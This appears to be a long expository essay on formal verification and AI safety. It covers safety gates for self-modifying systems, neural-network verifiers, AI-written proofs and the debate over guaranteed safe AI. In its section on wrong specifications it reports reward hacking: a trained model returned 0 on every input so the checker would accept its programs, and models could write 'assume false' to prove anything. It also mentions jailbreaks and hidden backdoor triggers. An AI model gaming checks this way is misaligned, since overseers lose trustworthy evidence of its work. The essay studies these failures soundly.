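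A second result covers every schedule by counting changes over a fixed period. Suppose the scores of unsafe changes follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of safe changes follow one centred on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their separation is then 1. The system will propose N = 1,000,000 changes, with a total risk budget of 1. Spreading the risk evenly is best, so the gate may accept an unsafe change with probability one in a million. To achieve this, it must reject every score below about 4.75. A safe change has to land 3.75 standard deviations above its own average to pass, which happens about 87 times in a million. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the ceiling is

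N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/N) + 1) ≈ 87.

A sound verifier that passes half of all safe changes would accept about 500,000. Both figures are for the case where all million proposals are safe, while the risk budget is calculated as if all of them were unsafe. If half are safe, the gap remains, at about 44 versus 250,000.

### What the comparison assumes

The pass rate of one half is an assumption, and it depends on making very small changes. Scrivens's verifier starts from parameters already shown to be safe with a margin. It also needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much behaviour can change for each unit of change in the parameters. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius, and the verifier accepts any change smaller than the radius. For a simulated obstacle-avoiding robot controlled by a 240-parameter network, the margin was 0.326 and the constant 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073.

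In the companion paper *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen learned gates on the same kind of controller, and none came close to meeting the two conditions. One network classified all its training examples correctly, yet its false acceptance rate averaged 26% over 200 steps. But the changes in these tests were typically about twenty times as long as the verifier's radius. By Scrivens's figures, the verifier would pass fewer than one in a million changes of that size. It would pass half only if the changes were about thirty times smaller, so the comparison of 87 with 500,000 uses large changes for one gate and small ones for the other.

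The verifier also accepts some changes and rejects others, so the ceiling can't apply to all rules that do this. It doesn't apply to the verifier because the verifier measures the length of a change, and the proof shows that every change shorter than the radius is safe, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap in that region. A learned gate that happened to accept only those changes would also have a false acceptance rate of zero, though nobody could be sure of it.

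More evidence about each change can also reduce the overlap. With a separation of 5, the same formula gives almost 600,000 accepted changes, more than the verifier accepts. Averaging 25 scores with independent errors would raise a separation of 1 to 5, although tests of the same model often miss the same problems. Scrivens's experiments also suggest that more evidence helps. Most of the learned gates used only the controller's parameters or summaries of them. Three others could run the full safety simulation, and two of these made no false acceptances, but they needed much more computation. Scrivens lists further exceptions, including parameters that take only fixed values and systems restricted in advance to a safe set of changes. The calculations also assume that the mix of proposals stays the same, which is doubtful for a system that keeps changing. The version of the first result that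 allows the mix to vary requires risk to fall faster.

### From small controllers to language models

A system can change only a little within one radius, so Scrivens's method moves to the best point inside it, measures a new margin and constant there, and repeats. This raised the obstacle-avoiding controller's performance by about 10% over ten rounds. For a simulated arm with added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, and progress almost stopped. In one of five runs of that experiment, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 checks. The gate used an estimated constant, and a verifier can accept unsafe changes if its constants are wrong.

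Scrivens has proved constants for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but at the largest size, the proved radius was more than 700 times smaller than the estimated one.

The first language model in the demonstrations is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens allowed changes only to an added set of 147,456 parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. A model that became abusive but still predicted text well would therefore have counted as safe. Scrivens estimated the constant from random probes and multiplied the estimate by five for caution. All 50 sampled changes inside the radius were safe, but with a sample that small, a few percent of the changes inside it could still be unsafe.

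Scrivens capped the radius in this test at 2.53, half the length of the starting parameter vector. Without the cap, the radius would have been about 97, the margin of 16.31 divided by the estimated constant of 0.168. Eight of 100 changes outside the cap were unsafe. If any of them was shorter than 97, the estimated constant was too low, and the gate would have accepted an unsafe change without the cap. The 50 safe samples are therefore weak evidence that the estimate was right.

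The largest demonstration used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, again with an estimated constant. Over 200 training steps, the gate accepted 158 changes based on their length alone, and the other 42 passed a ten-prompt safety test. With a stricter 50-prompt test, 20 of 49 checks failed, and the final model also failed. Scrivens reasonably presents this as a test of the mechanism, not of the safety test, but the only property the gate protected was passing a short list of prompts.

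The verifier also does not check whether a change is an improvement. The Gödel machine requires a proof that each rewrite is better, while Scrivens's gate requires only a proof that each change is safe, and leaves the search for better parameters to ordinary optimisation. This makes proof much easier, because a developer can state a limit on a robot's path without defining everything the robot should do well. It also means that 500,000 accepted changes may add up to less progress than 87. Scrivens's results therefore bear mainly on claim (c), that nobody should let an unverified system improve itself. They give a reason to want proof where one unsafe change would be a disaster and the system will make very many changes. Like the theorems on automatic checks, they give little support to claim (b), because a system can still improve even if its gate sometimes errs.

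## Proofs about neural networks and about programs that AI writes

Scrivens's verifier limits how much a network's behaviour can change when its parameters change. Most proofs about networks instead hold the parameters fixed and establish what the network does for every input in some region, such as every picture that differs slightly from a given one. Other researchers prove properties of the programs that a network writes. For large language models, this work has progressed much further than proofs about the networks themselves.

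### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a parameter, adds up the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. The whole network is therefore a fixed formula, and a program called a verifier can calculate limits on its output for infinitely many inputs at once.

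Consider a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. The quickest method finds the lowest and highest values each part can take. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The ReLU of x2 also lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The method adds two maxima that can't occur together, because the first part reaches 1 only when x2 is 0, and the second only when x2 is 1.

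The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the inputs into two cases:

- If x1 is at least x2, the first part equals x1 − x2. Then y = x1 − x2 + x2 = x1, which is at most 1.
- If x1 is less than x2, the first part is 0. Then y = x2, which is also at most 1.

So y never exceeds 1, and the specification holds for every input in the region.

The difficulty is that each unit whose sum might be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. The second unit in the example needed no split because x2 is never negative, and a good verifier finds as many such units as it can.

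It also uses a bound that takes less computation and accounts for inputs the units share. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting this line into the formula gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. If the specification had allowed values up to 1.6, this bound would have proved it without a split. The best current tools compute bounds of this kind, stop if the bounds are tight enough to prove the specification, and otherwise split and repeat. They also search for a counterexample, an input that violates the specification. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout.

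### From ACAS Xu to the verification competitions

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues made this kind of proof practical for small networks in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex. They tried it on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One specification is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear.

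Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the specification in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. These competitions count either result as "solved", so a high share of solved instances doesn't mean that the networks are safe.

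*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools. The 2026 competition had thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

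| Network | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
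| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The 94% covers only the competition's benchmarks, so it doesn't estimate how many networks in use a verifier could handle. The competing teams vote on which benchmarks count, and the people who propose a benchmark choose networks and time limits that give the tools a chance of succeeding. Some proposers also remove the easy cases, which lowers the percentage.

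A neural network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 123 of 200 questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The people who proposed those questions had already removed the easiest ones, but they also regard transformers as intrinsically harder to verify. A transformer repeatedly multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products less tightly than they bound ReLU. Language models are also transformers, and have up to millions of times more parameters than these vision transformers.

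Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this makes it less accurate. One 2026 benchmark includes a network trained this way to sort small pictures into ten classes. It classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% classified correctly and 35.5% also proved.

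The verifiers are themselves unverified software. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions in the vision transformer benchmark and got full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. Those proofs may have been right, but ACT made ten errors elsewhere. The people who proposed the benchmark also warn that it is poor at exposing false proofs.

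The second-place tool, Vibecheck, is largely the work of the AI coding assistant Claude Code, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used to create it in two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in testing, but they would like stronger evidence. In the long term, they want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds every number it computes, so what they prove may not hold for the network as it runs.

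### Why there is no such proof that a chatbot is harmless

Most of these specifications concern stability, meaning that a small change to a particular input does not change the answer. Others require a database component to return a larger estimate for a larger query, a power grid model to stay within the limits on the lines, or a controller to bring a simulated drone back to a steady state. All of these requirements can be written as inequalities between numbers.

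One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences into two classes, although its proposers introduce it with the danger of chatbots giving harmful medical advice. To build a specification, the proposers took a sentence and generated variants of it with typos, changed words or new phrasing. A separate language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the proposers drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The classifier must put every point in the box in the same class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662.

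Neither result covers a chatbot's advice. A proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a rephrasing that nobody generated could fall outside the box. A counterexample might not correspond to any sentence. The researchers suggest a more modest use, in which a verified classifier screens what reaches a larger system.

Work on actual language models has not gone beyond stability either. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the most likely next word from GPT-2, which Scrivens also used, stays the same when the numbers representing the input shift slightly. The method certified 40% of 50 samples for shifts of up to 0.002, which are far too small to turn one word into another. The certificates also depend on a bound multiplied by a safety factor, which the researchers checked by sampling. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the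 samples, but they chose 2 because smaller factors had let some false certificates through. With a factor of 2, they found no false certificates in 150 checks of GPT-2, which is good evidence but not a proof.

Faster verifiers would help to prove that a model is stable, but not that its advice is harmless, because nobody can write a specification of harmless advice. Advice to take ibuprofen is harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with kidney disease, so whether a sentence is harmful depends on facts that aren't in the text. The proof would also have to cover every conversation anyone might have, and a proof about inputs close to one prompt doesn't extend to other prompts. Each word that a model outputs becomes part of its input, so uncertainty about the first word carries over to everything after it. A developer can specify exactly that a system must never output a particular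 string, but filtering the output, as Melo and colleagues suggest, is easier than proving anything about the network.

### What a proof about a program buys

Programs are easier to verify than neural networks because people write them in parts that each have a purpose, and a proof can follow the same structure.

The first is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet a specification of everything the core should do. The proof rules out faults that several common kinds of attack rely on, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof took about 20 person-years and is about 200,000 lines long.

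The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler, but the proof still assumed that the hardware was correct. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let a program work out the contents of protected memory from tiny differences in timing. The proof was still valid, but its model of a processor didn't include timing, so seL4's maintainers had to add a defence for the affected machines.

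Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its central parts come with a proof that the translation preserves what the original program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested eleven compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

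CompCert's errors were all in places that the proof didn't cover. Some were in the part that first reads the C code, which nobody had verified at the time. Others came from the formal description of one processor, which left out a limit on how large a number can fit in an instruction. Testing that used about six years of computing time found no wrong translations in the verified parts.

Little software comes with a proof because proofs take so much work to write. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), puts the usual ratio at three to ten lines of proof per line of code and notes that large projects often take experts years. Language models might reduce this work. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), researchers use them to write proofs about seL4.

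### When a model writes both the program and the proof

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what the model has to supply. A program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the specification is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. A checker can't confirm this by running the loop, because n could be any number. It needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that after i passes the total is i(i + 1)/2. This holds at the start, when i and the total are both 0. If it holds after i passes, the next pass adds i + 1, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it still holds. When the loop ends, i equals n, and the specification follows. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, does the algebra automatically once someone has written the invariant.

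*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do "vericoding", in which the model gets a formal specification and must write a program together with a proof that the program meets it. If the checker rejects an answer, the model sees the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts. The benchmark covers Dafny, Verus (which checks programs in the language Rust) and Lean. Max Tegmark, one of the strict advocates of proof before deployment, is a co-author.

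| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The commonly quoted figures, 82%, 44% and 27%, are in the middle column and count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Most solutions need fewer than 100 lines. Some of the gap between the languages might have come from the tasks, which were partly different. But *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models matching specifications in all three languages and again found Dafny the easiest. Dafny leaves routine steps to an automatic solver, while Verus makes the model deal with details such as numbers too large for the machine's memory cells. In Lean, the model must search through many more possible proof steps.

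Researchers have mostly tested later models on other benchmarks. One of these, DafnyBench, is easier because the program is already written and the model only has to restore missing hints, such as invariants. The best score was 68% in June 2024, and Bursuc and colleagues reached 89% with Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a system that feeds the checker's error messages back to the model for up to 20 rounds.

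They also translated 250 programming competition problems into Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them with one attempt and no feedback. Their system solved 56.4% overall and 28% of the hard problems. Much of a model's apparent skill at writing proofs therefore depends on how many times it can run the checker.

Scores are much lower when the system must also write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that their system succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on 687 competition problems in Rust. The best earlier result was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests, and scores have risen too fast for any of these figures to be treated as a limit.

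### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker can't confirm that a specification matches what people wanted, because their intent exists only in their heads or in ordinary language. If the specification is wrong, a valid proof shows only that the system meets that wrong specification.

Tan saw this while training a seven-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. The model earned full reward when the checker accepted its program and a small reward if the program only compiled. Its average reward on unseen problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, but Tan found that some of the programs did nothing useful. One problem asked for a calculation about packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program returned 0 for every input, and Dafny accepted it. In the terms of Moser and colleagues, the gate was sound for the proxy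 score but unsound for the true one, and the model had learned to write programs that passed the check without solving the problem.

Tan counts a second pattern as a failure, but it is less worrying. In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification included the formula for the answer, and the model's program called it. This is little evidence of the model's skill, but the program is correct and would serve someone who wanted the area.

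Tan then used another language model to screen all 2,334 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark, and kept only the 1,149 that seemed faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. A larger model, trained on these with up to four attempts per problem, solved 31% of those held back for evaluation. Bursuc and colleagues had inspected a sample of successful solutions themselves, and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

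A program can even pass a checker with almost no specification. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python, and ran it on a standard set of simple coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% contained no statement about what the result should be. For those programs, the checker had confirmed only that they would finish and would not break certain basic rules, much like the proof that TimSort never crashes. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately written specification. The 1.9% somewhat understates the share of useful proofs, because a good specification can also be inside the program itself, but this caveat does not apply to the 94.7%.

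Their own system rejects any program whose proof isn't tied to a separate specification. This helps, but on two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the translation into Rust were correct, the specifications in those cases must have been wrong or incomplete.

The competition problems of Breen and colleagues show the reverse situation, in which the specifications were good but didn't cover running time or memory. The researchers ran 127 proved programs on the original tests, and 89 failed. None of the 89 gave a wrong answer. They ran out of time or memory, partly because Dafny produces slow Python code. Anyone who also needs a fast program has to specify the speed or test it.

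Developers can catch some weak specifications by trying them on answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good specification accepts 7 and rejects 0. A specification that requires only a result of at least 0 accepts both, which shows that it is too weak. But this check is a form of testing, so it can miss flaws that the chosen examples don't reveal.

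### Mathematics settles the statement first

In mathematics, the specification usually exists before anyone looks for a proof. A conjecture is an exact statement, and mathematicians have often studied it for decades. A proof has no unwritten requirements to meet, so it can be ugly, slow or thousands of pages long and still succeed.

This is why an AI system can settle an open problem without anyone having verified the system. Tan reports that Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, has solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. Aristotle wrote both the statements and the proofs in Lean. To rely on such a proof, a mathematician has to check that the Lean statement matches Erdős's problem, but doesn't have to know how Aristotle found the argument or how often it had been wrong before.

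Translating ordinary mathematical language into Lean still takes care and can be slow. Tan also cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians formalised a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's. A team of experts took a month to translate just the statement of the key intermediate theorem. But they only had to do this once, and other experts could compare the translation with a definition they already agreed on. A company that wants a good customer service chatbot has no agreed definition to use for comparison.

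### The checker carries the guarantee

A model that writes proofs can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the checker rejects the other 99, which uses computing time but does not lead anyone to trust an invalid proof. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes this approach, in which a language model generates plausible candidates and the Dafny checker guarantees that the ones it accepts are correct. The model can be opaque because users rely on the checker, not the model, for correctness.

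This works only if the model can't change what counts as a proof. Dafny's "assume" command makes the checker accept a fact without proof. A model that writes "assume false" can prove anything, because every statement follows from a false one. Breen and colleagues therefore reject programs that use such commands, and compare each specification with the original to check that the model hasn't weakened it. The checker must also be correct. Lean relies on a small core to check every proof, so that people can inspect the core or write a second version to compare. The tools in the neural network competitions are much larger, which is one reason the competitions' organisers want proofs that a simpler program can check.

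Under these conditions, claim (a), that an unverified system cannot work reliably enough to use, is false for any task with an exact specification and a sound checker. But the guarantee covers only each accepted program or proof, not the model that wrote it. A model may write a provably correct sorting program and then give bad advice or delete the wrong file.

The same applies when AI systems help build their successors. A model could write the software that trains the next model and prove that the software performs every calculation its designers specified. But the trained network would still be billions of numbers, and nobody would have a specification to check it against.

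## The case for requiring proof before deployment, and the objections

The people who most want proof before deployment know that nobody can verify a large language model, and they see this as a reason to build AI systems differently. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the fullest case for claim (c), that nobody should deploy an unverified system or let it improve itself. It argues that proof is probably the only way for people to keep control of AI more capable than themselves.

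### An attacker looks for the failures

Testing on typical inputs estimates how often a system fails in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the inputs that make it fail. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail on one prompt in a billion. A million prompts from ordinary users have about a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker who works out what the failing prompts have in common can cause a failure every time. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger in a model that would be as hard to find as a modern cipher is to break.

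Tegmark and Omohundro turn this into a general argument with Gödel's completeness theorem, which is a different result from his incompleteness theorem. By the completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason roughly as follows:

1. A computer has a finite number of possible states.
2. If a safety property holds whatever happens, it therefore has a proof. In the worst case, the proof works through every state the computer could reach.
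3. If the property has no proof, something must be able to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may find the violation, and will exploit it if the AI is malicious or works for someone who is.

The first three steps are correct for an exact description of a computer, but the fourth doesn't always follow. If a random 128-bit key protects a computer, nobody can prove that an outsider will never get in, because an outsider might guess the key. But trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. Cryptographers accept the small risk of a lucky guess, and prove that a successful attack is very unlikely instead of impossible. A missing proof also doesn't show that a system has a flaw, because a proof may exist that nobody has found. The argument is still a good reason to distrust tests when the attacker may be much better at finding flaws than the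 testers were.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a system must be safe and that people must know it is. An adversary can fake evidence or manipulate people's beliefs, but it can't get a correct checker to accept an invalid proof. The checker can also be very short. The one for MetaMath, a language that can express all of mainstream mathematics, has only 300 lines.

Under one proposal, powerful hardware would refuse to run any program without a proof that it complies with agreed safety standards. Its proponents compare this to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it may sell a new drug. The comparison supports requiring developers to show that a product is safe, but not requiring mathematical proof, because drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients.

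Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn a task, and then researchers or another AI would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that networks are better than other programs at learning but not at running what they have learned, so the rewritten version needn't be slower. Nobody has rewritten anything like a chatbot this way. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may have to be as capable as a person before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think waiting until then would be too late.

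### What "guaranteed safe" means

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for something less strict. Their "guaranteed safe" AI has three parts. Consider an AI that controls an insulin pump:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. Here it would be a set of equations for how a dose changes a patient's blood sugar, with ranges to allow for differences between patients.
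- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million per year.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, a proof can cover only the pump's inputs and outputs. It could show that the pump never delivers more than a certain dose per hour, but not that the patient will be well.

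The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit, provided the estimate becomes accurate as the verifier uses more computing power.

They also rank world models by how much safety each would provide. At the lowest level there is no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. An opaque simulator learned from data is slightly better. Higher levels include models that experts have fully audited and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. At the highest level the developer needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They rank specifications similarly, from the impressions of human judges, to handwritten rules for narrow properties,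 to a complete account of everything people might want. One system can combine levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

A world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

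(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of making no errors is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Raising it to 99.9% over 10,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in ten million. The verifier can't provide the error rate, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. The guarantee therefore rests partly on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on.

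### "This DNA sequence is harmless"

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which terrorists use an AI to design a deadly virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA. The safeguards they propose include synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety, and AI design tools that reject anything not "provably safe for humans".

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in a human body does, so they can't list every way a new sequence might interfere with it. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates promise too much.

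*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, names this talk and a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson as the most substantial critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that biology has no complete set of rules to put into symbols. The only precise way to predict what a new virus will do would be to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

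A simulation also needs accurate data about its starting conditions. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that resolution would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people must infer from observation. They suggest making that inference cautiously, but Dickson doesn't consider this a solution.

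Omohundro has replied that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and a gatekeeper, a small trusted program between the AI and the synthesis machine, would refuse everything else. Hatfield-Dodds had read the paper fairly, since "provably safe for humans" means more than "on an approved list". But the revised proposal is much more practical. Its specification is exact, because it requires only that the machine make no sequence outside the board's signed list. Engineers could prove this about the machine's software with the methods that Klein and colleagues used for seL4, if the hardware behaves as they assume.

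That proof would not show whether the listed sequences are harmless. The board would have to judge this from experiments and experience, as biologists do now. It would also have to consider whether someone could join two harmless sequences into a dangerous one. A laboratory that wanted to make something new would have to wait for approval, so the gate would reject a great deal of useful research.

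A list of forbidden sequences would allow new research, but it would be easier to evade. A stretch of DNA 200 letters long has 600 variants that differ from it by one letter and about 179,000 that differ by two. Some of these would be as dangerous as the original, but a check for exact matches would miss them. A machine could reject anything similar to a forbidden sequence, but then biologists would have to decide how similar a sequence must be to be rejected.

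### Whether a rough model is enough

The approved list is an extreme case of a method that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for anything too complicated to predict. The model allows a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of it, so nobody needs to simulate a body or a brain.

The drawback is that the range of behaviour the model allows may be too wide to be useful. Suppose a self-driving car needs two seconds to stop, and the model allows a pedestrian to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car is provably safe only if nobody is within 6 metres of the road it will cover while braking, so it would have to drive very slowly on most city streets. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, who study the verification of AI systems, warn that with a wide enough range of behaviour by other vehicles, an accident might always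 be possible. Narrowing the range makes the car usable, but then the proof doesn't cover people who act outside that range.

The approach looks weakest against persuasion. Its defenders intend it for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, which would make them unsafe to talk to directly. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a specification that rules this out, or a model of human psychology broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. The reader also asked what share of valuable work such systems could do if they were limited to tasks with checkable solutions.

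Dalrymple and colleagues have two general replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. One is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out elaborate plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This isn't convincing, because a planner needs only one route that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a proof has to cover every way events could unfold. For example, someone who releases a virus doesn't need to know who will fall ill. The AI's ability to predict might also be contained in a network that nobody can inspect.

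Their better reply is that any plan for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds answers that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would prefer to ask directly what could go wrong and why. Both methods can miss something. With a formal model, others can check each step from the assumptions to the conclusion, but it takes far more work, and the result may look more certain than the assumptions justify.

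Dickson also objects to settling for estimates, because a guarantee that a synthesis machine never makes a pathogen would be much more valuable than an estimate that it does so 1% of the time. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the guaranteed safe approach never relied on a failure rate of zero, and that its specifications can state an acceptable probability of harm. That corrects Dickson's account of the proposal, but a proven limit of one in a billion on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the world model used to prove it.

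### Designing for proof

Omohundro's main answer to the critics is that engineers can design systems so that proof is possible, instead of trying to verify whatever systems already exist. This deals with the undecidability objection, which concerns programs in general. He agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying the inside of a large language model is probably impractical. Instead, the model would submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would check only the proof.

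Dickson's example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 shows how much such a design can leave out. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the spacecraft's software had no internal faults, but the check didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

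Dickson argues that a proof that a drone will never cause harm would be worth a lot of money, so the absence of such proofs is evidence that they aren't feasible. Omohundro accepts that this is some evidence, but blames the amount of labour that proofs used to take, which he expects AI to greatly reduce. For software, he has largely been right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer Dickson's point about DNA or drones, however, because those cases lack the necessary specification, world model and data.

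### What happened to ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the guaranteed safe approach into practice. It committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. In a call for research teams, ARIA (2025) said it aimed to combine world models and proofs to build "gatekeeper" AI that would control the risks of other AI agents. The founders hoped a successful demonstration would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

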